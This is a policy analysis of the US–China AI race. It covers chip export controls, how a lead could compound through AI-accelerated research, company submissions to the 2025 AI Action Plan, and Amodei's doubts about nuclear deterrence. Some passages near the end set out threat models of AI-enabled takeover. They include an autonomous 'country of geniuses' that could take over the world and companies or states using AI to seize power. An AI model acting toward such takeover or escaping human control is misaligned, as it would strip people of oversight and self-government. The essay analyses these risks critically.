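If, as Amodei argues, manufacturing would decide the contest when American and Chinese AI are equal, it would also offset part of an American lead. A country six months ahead in drone design but far behind in drone production may not have a military advantage. Amodei's case therefore requires either a lead large enough to outweigh Chinese industry or AI that quickly rebuilds American industry, and he doesn't estimate how large the lead or how quick the rebuilding must be. He also reasons from only two cases, though many lie between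 them. With 300,000 chips, China might still build powerful AI, but later and with fewer copies.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* described the choice as an ultimatum between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. Amodei had tried to soften this in a footnote, writing that everyone should benefit from AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that the controls were aimed only at military dominance.

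He told ChinaTalk that an American company might separate the two by renting Chinese customers access to a model. It could serve those developing a cancer drug or a more efficient way to produce energy, and block anyone who asked how to build a hydrogen bomb or find and target nuclear submarines. This might work for rented models, but chip controls can't be used to separate them, because the same chips can train a medical model or a military one.

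Preventing Chinese dominance is a more modest aim than dominating China, and parity would achieve it if parity were stable. Amodei thinks parity would tip towards China, so he recommends an American lead. He told ChinaTalk that the plan was to negotiate international rules from a position of strength, not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work. A lead would also leave time for caution, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front.

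### How a lead could reinforce itself

A two-year gap is unlikely to produce a long-lasting lead unless the gap becomes more valuable over time. Amodei's argument relies on the lead reinforcing itself as AI helps to make smarter AI, though he calls this only a possibility. He and Pottinger were more confident in the op-ed, where they wrote that AI gains would "likely compound" and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger in the decades after.

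An invented example shows what this requires. Two countries follow the same path of AI improvement, four months apart, measured by how much useful research their AI can do. If that amount doubles every six months, the leader is always two-thirds of a doubling ahead. Its AI can therefore do 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as much research as the follower's, and this ratio stays the same even as both countries improve enormously.

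Now suppose that better AI speeds up research, so that each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last. The first takes 6 months, the next 4.8, then 3.8, then 3.1. The follower still reaches every level exactly four months after the leader. But once a doubling takes less than four months, the leader can fit more than a whole doubling into the gap, and the ratio passes 2. It then keeps growing:

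| Months since the leader started | Leader's AI | Follower's AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 14.6 | 8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 20.2 | 32 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 25.0 | 256 | 42 | 6.0 |
| 26.8 | 1,024 | 85 | 12 |

Such a path can't continue for long, because the doublings together take only 30 months, after which the formula gives infinite progress. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or ideas would slow the leader before then. If the leader hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it four months later and the ratio would fall back to 1. The leader's few months of great superiority would have a permanent effect only if it used them to do something the follower couldn't undo.

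Chip controls could make the advantage last longer by lengthening each of the follower's doublings, which would also widen the gap in months. This effect should grow stronger as AI replaces more human researchers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect that if AI systems fully build their own successors, the pace will depend on computing power and on how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

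### Does AI speed up AI research?

Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

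Claude's judgement was weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged the results and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Such bottlenecks limit the overall gain. If writing code takes half of research time and becomes instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast.

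By August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work without people.

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of improvement. The company reaches it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI.

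Seven weeks later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a stock-market filing of 10 November, said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain. So Anthropic now expects the doubling, although it could not find it in its data in September.

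METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this.

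The 1.9 figure calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and no other change of pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

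AI probably speeds up AI research at Anthropic, by a factor that may be close to two. But a lead reinforces itself only if the pace keeps rising. In the example above, a one-time doubling of pace would cut the doubling time from six months to three and raise the ratio from 1.6 to 2.5, where it would stay. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

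METR's figures also come from one American company. A Chinese company with slightly weaker AI might get the same boost a few months later, like the follower in the example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that voters in a popular chatbot comparison rated Alibaba's models only slightly below Anthropic's in March 2026.

### What a follower can copy

The example unrealistically assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Amodei himself expected both American and Chinese companies to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon. Companies can slow this by publishing less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a written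 explanation would help rivals that much, a lead in methods lasts only while the methods stay secret.

Distillation requires access only to the better model's answers, not to its developer's secrets. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models. He told ChinaTalk that some companies hid their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and that preventing it would be a continuing struggle, like other problems in cybersecurity. Distillation can help a follower narrow the gap, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader because it relies on someone else having a better model. If it cut the gap in the example from four months to two, the leader's advantage would still pass a factor of 2, but about eight months later than with the four-month gap.

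Theft could close the gap at once. Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) wrote in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy* that China was already acting covertly to steal AI secrets. Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the best models from theft by states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the AI models themselves. He called Anthropic's security level at the time relatively ordinary for a technology company. It was two levels below the first one meant to stop states.

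He said a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to build the next one from it. The thief would also need chips. A country with an eleventh of America's computing power could run roughly an eleventh as many copies of the same model. Theft and copying therefore threaten a lead in methods much more than a lead in computing power, which is a good reason for Amodei to centre his case on chips.

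### Smuggling and China's own chips

Amodei's argument allows for some smuggling. In early 2025 he worried less about companies using foreign datacenters remotely than about companies owning chips, because a supplier can cut off remote access instantly, while a company that owns its chips can make "model after model". But a remote user keeps any model it has already trained, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that large-scale remote use would eventually have to stop. Anthropic has since complained about remote use.

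The US government can also relax the controls. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that his administration would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*.

Many critics thought the controls would backfire by pushing buyers towards Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger answered that other countries had little reason to switch, since Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. The objection is stronger for buyers in China. Every chip that Nvidia can't sell there leaves a customer for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Nvidia, which wants those sales, has made this argument. Phenomenal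 World (2025) judged that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

Amodei largely conceded the point to ChinaTalk, saying that China probably would catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, which made 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". In the op-ed, he and Pottinger had cited the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, who said the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing.

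The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when powerful AI will arrive. If it comes in 2028, the controls hold China back when it matters, and a strong Huawei in 2038 comes too late. If it comes in 2040, America will have spent 15 years giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. Brookings similarly argues that, without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may prove ineffective while needlessly shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Even if powerful AI arrives early, a two-year lead that then disappears, leaving China with powerful AI and its own chip factories, would justify the controls only if America had used those two years well.

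Tarun Chhabra has answered the critics by asking where China would be today without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that if China had the chips as well as its present talent and energy supply, it would be in a much tighter race with America. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Beijing was also promoting its own chip industry well before 2022, so critics have to show that the controls added to that effort. If the estimate Anthropic cites of Huawei's output is right, any extra push has not yet produced nearly as many chips as Nvidia could have supplied.

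## What OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House in March 2025

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025. On 6 February, about a week after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for suggestions through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could reply by 15 March, in at most 15 pages. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses.

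The plan's stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies from needlessly burdensome rules. Companies that wrote about dominance were therefore partly repeating the government's words, and OpenAI put a sentence from Trump's order at the top of its letter. The companies' requests and the reasons they gave for them are better evidence of their views than the slogans.

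### A forecast and a contest of systems

Anthropic's case rested on a forecast, which it gave in three different versions. In a ten-page document dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is an earliest date. A summary on its website said more firmly that the company expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic also told the White House, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

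Anthropic took four properties of powerful AI from Amodei's definition and kept the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but left out the millions of copies and the speed at which they work. Leaving out the copies matters because the military argument depends more on their number than on the ability of any one of them.

OpenAI's 15-page submission of 13 March described a contest between political systems. In it, Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". He wrote that America's AI industry was approaching AGI, but didn't say when it would arrive. He did say the CCP was "determined to overtake us" by 2030. That year comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan, so it is Beijing's target rather than a measure of how fast Chinese companies are progressing.

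Lehane cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". A week earlier, Anthropic had told the same office that chip controls had "effectively constrained" America's rivals. The two claims could both be right if the gap would have closed faster without the controls, but they give quite different impressions of how well the existing policy was working.

Lehane also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the same pattern as in Amodei's coding example, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Both rules are hard to reconcile with a lasting lead. Ten times the resources would put a country only one fixed step ahead, which would be decisive only if that step were enormously valuable. Lehane wrote that OpenAI believes the value of each step rises very steeply, but he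 gave no evidence.

### Where OpenAI's framing came from

Altman had drawn the same contrast eight months earlier in his *Washington Post* op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He argued that either America and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian states would use AI to extend their power. Ma reported that he insisted there was "no third option". Altman also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world, and cited China's 2030 target.

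In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) reproduced, Altman predicted that authoritarian governments would keep AI's benefits to themselves. He wrote that if they took the lead, they would also spy on their own citizens in new ways, build "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries, and force American companies to share user data.

DeepSeek's R1 fit this account poorly, because a company in an autocracy had let anyone download its model for free. Lehane answered that users gave up their privacy and security, since Chinese law could require DeepSeek to hand over their data. The warning is fair for DeepSeek's own app, but much weaker for people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines. Altman's two options also leave out other possibilities, such as several countries having similar AI, or an agreement between rivals.

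OpenAI's submission repeated much of Altman's op-ed, including its calls for more infrastructure and a "commercial diplomacy" for AI. It largely dropped his idea of shared global norms, for which he had cited the body that coordinates internet domain names. Two of its five main subjects, state laws and copyright, were not among Altman's four steps.

Lehane defined democratic AI by three principles, none of which requires elections: a free market, freedom for developers and users, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or "to threaten or coerce other states". The Christian Science Monitor reported that OpenAI then offered to build datacenters in partner countries, with security controls in line with democratic values. The first partner OpenAI announced, in May 2025, was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. The ban on coercing other states is also hard to reconcile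 with Amodei's entente, which uses military superiority as a threat.

### What each company asked for

Google replied too, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. The three companies' main requests compare as follows:

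| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Tighter controls, including on Nvidia's H20 | Strict controls on China, fewer limits elsewhere | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Government builds the capacity, and tests become compulsory if the evidence of risk warrants it | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | Voluntary |
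| State AI laws | No request | Federal override for companies that take part in testing | Federal override for frontier models |
| Copyright | No request | Protect AI training as fair use | Protect AI training as fair use |
| Electricity | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 | New transmission lines, faster permits, public finance | Faster permits and a better-planned grid |
| Federal use of AI | AI help wherever staff process text, images, audio or video | Faster approval, and custom models for classified work | Faster approval, with several suppliers |

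On chips, all three were responding to the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule let close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped purchases by a large middle group of countries, and barred China and other adversaries from buying them.

Anthropic wanted closer oversight of the middle group of countries. Buyers there could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and these orders did not count towards their country's cap. About thirty such orders would equal the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host datacenters with more than 50,000 American chips.

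OpenAI wanted to move countries out of the middle group and abolish the caps for trusted ones. Lehane used marketing terms to explain this, defining the "total addressable market" as every country except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that preferred to build on democratic AI. OpenAI wanted Washington to help as many countries as possible commit to democratic AI, and to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips.

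The two companies largely agreed about China but disagreed about countries such as Malaysia and India. Anthropic was concerned that chips could be smuggled through these countries, while OpenAI was concerned that they might buy Chinese technology if they couldn't buy American. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* later described OpenAI's approach as spreading AI in order to win and Anthropic's as withholding the chips AI needs, and noted that each position suited the company that held it.

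OpenAI's position also contained a contradiction. Lehane wanted to prohibit China from accessing democratic AI systems, but he also wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries, and anyone can download an open model, including Chinese companies. OpenAI released two open models that August.

Anthropic linked chip restrictions to the AI industry's security, arguing that the theft of a single frontier model would give China the product of chips it was not allowed to buy. It therefore wanted threat information from intelligence agencies to be shared with AI companies, faster security clearances, and government standards for protecting datacenters. It also wanted standards for keeping model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, encrypted even while a computer is using them. OpenAI proposed similar protections mainly as conditions for datacenters abroad.

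In support of testing, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It said DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, although Anthropic did not think R1 was yet capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, and to give testers classified computers. Lehane wanted to turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. Volunteers would get threat intelligence, easier routes to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

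Anthropic based its 50-gigawatt electricity target on a projection that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. The target would cover ten such training runs at once, or fewer if companies also used the power to run models for customers. In March, Lehane proposed a law on power lines as ambitious as the one that created the interstate highways, and special zones where AI projects could skip some environmental reviews. He did not set an overall electricity target.

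Both companies wanted the government to buy AI faster. Lehane complained that the main security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents. One criterion he suggested for a faster route was that a model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test, which measures ability and has little to do with security.

### What they claimed about military and cyber power

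Anthropic told the White House that AI could give America "strategic advantages when properly leveraged" and that computing would become "a defining element of national strength". It hoped America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries", but neither it nor OpenAI explained how AI would win a war. Anthropic's specific warnings were about other people using AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. It also urged the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, without saying what for.

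Lehane noted that China had ambitious targets for using AI in its military and security services. He came closest to describing an attack when he warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models and cause harm if foreigners built them into critical infrastructure. He also wanted the US government to pay for models trained on secret data for "geospatial intelligence or classified nuclear tasks". He didn't specify the nuclear tasks, which could range from detecting weapons tests to maintaining America's own warheads.

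Google discussed testing models for dangerous abilities and using AI to defend infrastructure against hackers, but made no claim about military advantage. Altman made the most direct claim about offensive power in his op-ed, where he mentioned "next-generation cyberweapons", but he attributed them to authoritarian states and didn't say how much damage they could do.

No company mentioned disabling a rival's forces, finding its submarines or escaping nuclear retaliation. Their broadest statements concern national strength in general and are consistent with an American advantage too small to win a war. A public letter to a science office would be an odd place to discuss a first strike, so the omission reveals little about what the companies privately believed. But the submissions don't support the claim that an AI lead would disarm China.

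### Which requests follow from the security argument

Google asked for federal override of state laws, fair use, more electricity and more government purchasing. It justified these requests mostly on grounds of innovation and economic growth, and mentioned China only in a passage about patents. So a company can make these requests without relying on the security argument, and it is unclear how much that argument adds.

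The proposals for chip controls and laboratory security depend most directly on the argument that democracies need a decisive lead in AI. Without a dangerous rival, there would be little reason to accept the lost chip sales. The argument also supports military adoption, because armed forces gain no advantage from a lead they don't use. Anthropic also proposed having AI process tax returns and veterans' health records, which would have to be justified on the ordinary grounds that it would save money or improve the service.

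Anthropic argued that a shortage of electricity in the United States could push developers to authoritarian countries with cheap power, where governments might steal their models or hold their datacenters hostage. That is a good reason to build the largest training clusters in America, but a much weaker reason to build datacenters there that serve ordinary customers.

Testing addresses a different danger. A terrorist could use an American model to make a pathogen even if China had no AI, so there would still be a case for testing if the race ended. Testing can also conflict with the goal of staying ahead, since a test that delays a release reduces the lead.

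The argument that state laws would hurt America in the race is weaker. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states and argued that such laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. That is plausible, but he didn't estimate the delay. If compliance took up 2 percent of a company's research effort, the company would lose about a week a year, and Amodei had measured the lead in months. Some state rules would even protect the lead. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that Lehane cited as an example of what to override, would have required developers to secure their models against theft. A single national rule may well be cheaper and clearer than fifty state rules, but that benefit doesn't depend on the race, and a strict national rule would provide it too.

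Lehane's most sweeping claim was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use all data and American ones lose fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. The security argument supports giving companies access to data, but it doesn't establish that the access should be free. Congress could let them train on everything and require them to pay for it, much as radio stations pay for songs. To show that this requirement would lose the race, OpenAI would have to show that the payments were unaffordable, and it gave no figures. According to Just Security, the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, proposed collaborative licensing in its own submission.

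Lehane listed four strategic advantages for China: its ability to marshal resources, its influence over countries that borrow from it, American state laws, and Western copyright rules. OpenAI wanted the last two changed.

### What the Action Plan adopted

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), on 23 July. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counted more than 90 federal actions, and McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* noted that the goals were not binding. In a foreword, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", stronger language than anything in the companies' letters.

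Anthropic responded the same day, saying that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The plan called for faster permits for datacenters and power, fewer obstacles to federal purchasing, and more AI in defence. It also kept the government's testing body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and supported research into how models work internally and how to control them. Its programme to sell American AI to allies resembled OpenAI's export strategy.

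The plan left other requests unmet. It did not settle the copyright question. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, which is much weaker than the federal override of state laws that OpenAI and Google wanted and that only Congress can enact. Trump went further in December 2025, ordering federal authorities to challenge some state laws.

Anthropic wanted the plan to do more to make leading developers report publicly on their safety tests. It preferred one national standard, but as long as the federal government failed to act, it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which it called too blunt.

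Anthropic's sharpest objection concerned the H20 chip. The US government had restricted it in April and reversed that decision in July, shortly before publishing a plan that endorsed denying advanced computing power to adversaries. Anthropic explained that newer models perform better when they can compute for longer on each question, and that a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data, limits how much of this computing they can do. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but it struggled to make enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Anthropic also denied that American chip sales would make China give up its plans for self-reliance.

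A match between a company's request and the plan doesn't prove that the company influenced it. The administration already favoured deregulation and faster building, and Just Security found that infrastructure, state laws, export controls and government adoption recurred across submissions from companies, business groups and think tanks. Requests the administration did not already favour are a better test of influence, and Anthropic did not get what it wanted on two of these, the H20 and compulsory transparency.

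The administration had also announced in May that it would scrap the diffusion rule, so it adopted neither Anthropic's proposal to tighten the rule nor OpenAI's proposal to loosen it.

### Later submissions

In September 2025, OSTP asked which federal rules were holding AI back (*Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lehane (2025) sent the office a second letter on 27 October, this time mainly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024.

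The comparison shows that China builds power stations much faster, but those stations also supply steelworks and homes, and electricity doesn't make up for the chips China lacks. In this letter, Lehane asked for tax credits for manufacturers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and federal loans for power lines, but not for tighter limits on chip sales to China. He estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years. Most of this is industrial policy, which people can support or oppose without having a view on whether AI will decide wars.

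The letter's security proposals were more specific than those OpenAI made in March. OpenAI offered to help build a "Classified Stargate", a set of secret datacenters for defence and intelligence agencies, with some of the money coming from private investors. It again proposed exempting companies that cooperated with CAISI from state laws on frontier models. The exemption would make voluntary testing more attractive, but a company could use it to escape a binding state law by joining a programme that might demand less.

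The government later expanded voluntary testing through CAISI's agreements to evaluate companies' models before release. Cybersecurity Dive called these agreements the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of threats from powerful AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint from a developer, apparently OpenAI, for what it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would write the substance of state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law before overriding the states. CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. In March 2025, by contrast, Lehane had proposed exempting companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay on policy.

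## The January 2026 essay and the doubt about nuclear deterrence

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei questioned whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country whose enemy had powerful AI. Anthropic had not mentioned nuclear deterrence in its March 2025 letter to the White House.

Amodei raises the question in the part of the essay about states and other large organisations that might use AI to seize power. He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast as everyone else suddenly appears. Terrorists helped by a few of them could kill millions, but Amodei worries more about a government that commanded them all. He explains in a footnote that small groups can cause great destruction where defence is hard, but seizing power takes enough strength to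 overcome everyone else. The danger of a takeover therefore comes from those who are already strong or closest to AI.

His forecast is more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. He sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the same day, attributed to him a "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10 percent.

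### A war between humans and mice

If one country's military owned the whole "country of geniuses" and other countries had nothing equivalent, Amodei finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves. The owner would constantly outsmart them, as in "a war between humans and mice". If the owner also used AI to repress its own people, the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship.

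The comparison to mice describes a monopoly on AI, but with a lead of six months or two years, the weaker side would still have AI that had recently been the best in the world. Mice also can't retaliate, so the comparison holds between nuclear powers only if deterrence fails.

Amodei lists four tools that he thinks tend to favour autocracies, although some have legitimate uses in defence:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** An AI on board would steer each of millions or billions of armed drones, and a more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world. Such a swarm might defeat any military and also follow every citizen around. AI would also help to design better drones, build them faster and protect them against electronic attack.
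- **Surveillance.** Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly, and suppress disloyalty before it spread.
- **Propaganda.** An AI agent that got to know someone over years might be able to brainwash many or even most people into a chosen ideology.
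- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, would advise a ruler on diplomacy, war, research and the economy, and on how best to use the other tools.

The evidence for these uses of AI is uneven. Drones already matter greatly in Ukraine, though Amodei notes that most are not fully autonomous. China already uses AI to watch its people, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. For brainwashing, he relies on reports of "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", which show that chatbots strongly affect some users but are a weak basis for a claim about most people.

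Thezvi objects that surveillance should come low on Amodei's list, because a government whose AI could break into every computer in the world could do far worse things. This would be a good objection if Amodei were ranking the most destructive uses of AI, but he chose tools that help rulers take and keep power. He also expects a "country of geniuses" to find other such tools he hasn't thought of.

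### Who might use the tools

Amodei then ranks those who might misuse AI in this way, starting with the most worrying. He considers how much AI they have, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression.

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there and in the autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology.
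2. **Democracies with strong AI.** American law restricts searches and the use of soldiers as police, but AI tools need so few operators that a small group might get around such safeguards. Some democracies are already letting them erode. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.
3. **Other non-democratic countries with large datacenters.** Most have no company that can build frontier models, but their governments could seize a datacenter and run the AI inside it. Amodei sees some benefit in building datacenters abroad, particularly if companies from democracies control them, but urges caution about very large ones.
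4. **AI companies.** They train the models, control datacenters and reach up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they might brainwash. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to include them.

Thezvi calls the low ranking of AI companies "curious". Earlier in the essay, Amodei says a "country of geniuses" acting on its own would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world. Thezvi points out that if AI can do that, whoever controls it can too. A company with such an AI might not need an army or anyone's consent.

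The best reply is that governments have authority over companies, and could use police or soldiers to seize a datacenter before the AI inside had built anything to stop them. But officials would have to know what was happening in time. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is sufficient. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda.

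### The deterrence passage

Amodei raises nuclear weapons as a possible objection to his fears. A country facing conquest by autonomous weapons could threaten a nuclear response, so perhaps the attacker would never begin. He replies that he is "not totally sure" this threat would work against a country of geniuses. He thinks it possible that powerful AI could find ways to:

- detect and strike nuclear submarines;
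- conduct influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure;
- launch a cyberattack against the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

He doesn't explain how AI would do these things or estimate how likely they are. He adds that an attacker might not need to defeat the deterrent, because AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. For example, if a country's voters and ministers slowly came to favour a foreign power's wishes, the country would still have its nuclear weapons but nobody to use them against.

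Striking submarines would destroy weapons. Influencing the operators of nuclear weapons would leave the weapons in place but might keep anyone from firing them. Attacking the satellites would take away a country's warning of a strike, but any submarines that survived the strike could still retaliate. None of the three attacks alone amounts to a disarming first strike, and Amodei does not claim that AI could carry one out.

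He concedes that "maybe these things aren't feasible" and that the deterrent may still work, but considers the stakes too high to take the risk. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't know whether deterrence would remain stable. He called its stability an example of something people take for granted that AI might make uncertain.

This argument is precautionary, so it doesn't depend on deterrence being likely to fail. If there were a 5 percent chance that AI would make a country's nuclear weapons useless, its government would be unwise to rely on them alone.

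Amodei fears that an autocracy with superior AI could conquer "us" despite the democracies' own nuclear deterrent. He doesn't propose that democracies disable China's weapons. But his reasoning also gives China grounds to fear an American lead, because officials in Beijing can't be sure that their forces would survive an American "country of geniuses," and the stakes are just as high for them. He doesn't discuss how China might respond.

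### Hardening, bluffs and misjudgement

In a footnote, Amodei accepts that his doubt is also a reason to make nuclear forces more secure, and he says nuclear-armed democracies should do so. But nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it, so he doesn't want governments to assume that more secure forces will solve the problem.

Governments may enlarge their arsenals as well as secure them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, including by deploying more strategic weapons and adding "more usable" tactical ones for regional wars. Doubts about AI could add to that build-up, even if better protection for existing weapons would do more to address those doubts.

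In another footnote, Amodei considers a nuclear deterrent that still works technically. He suggests that an attacker might call the democracies' bluff, because it is unclear whether they would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering them. People might see such an attack as more severe than a conventional one but less severe than a nuclear one.

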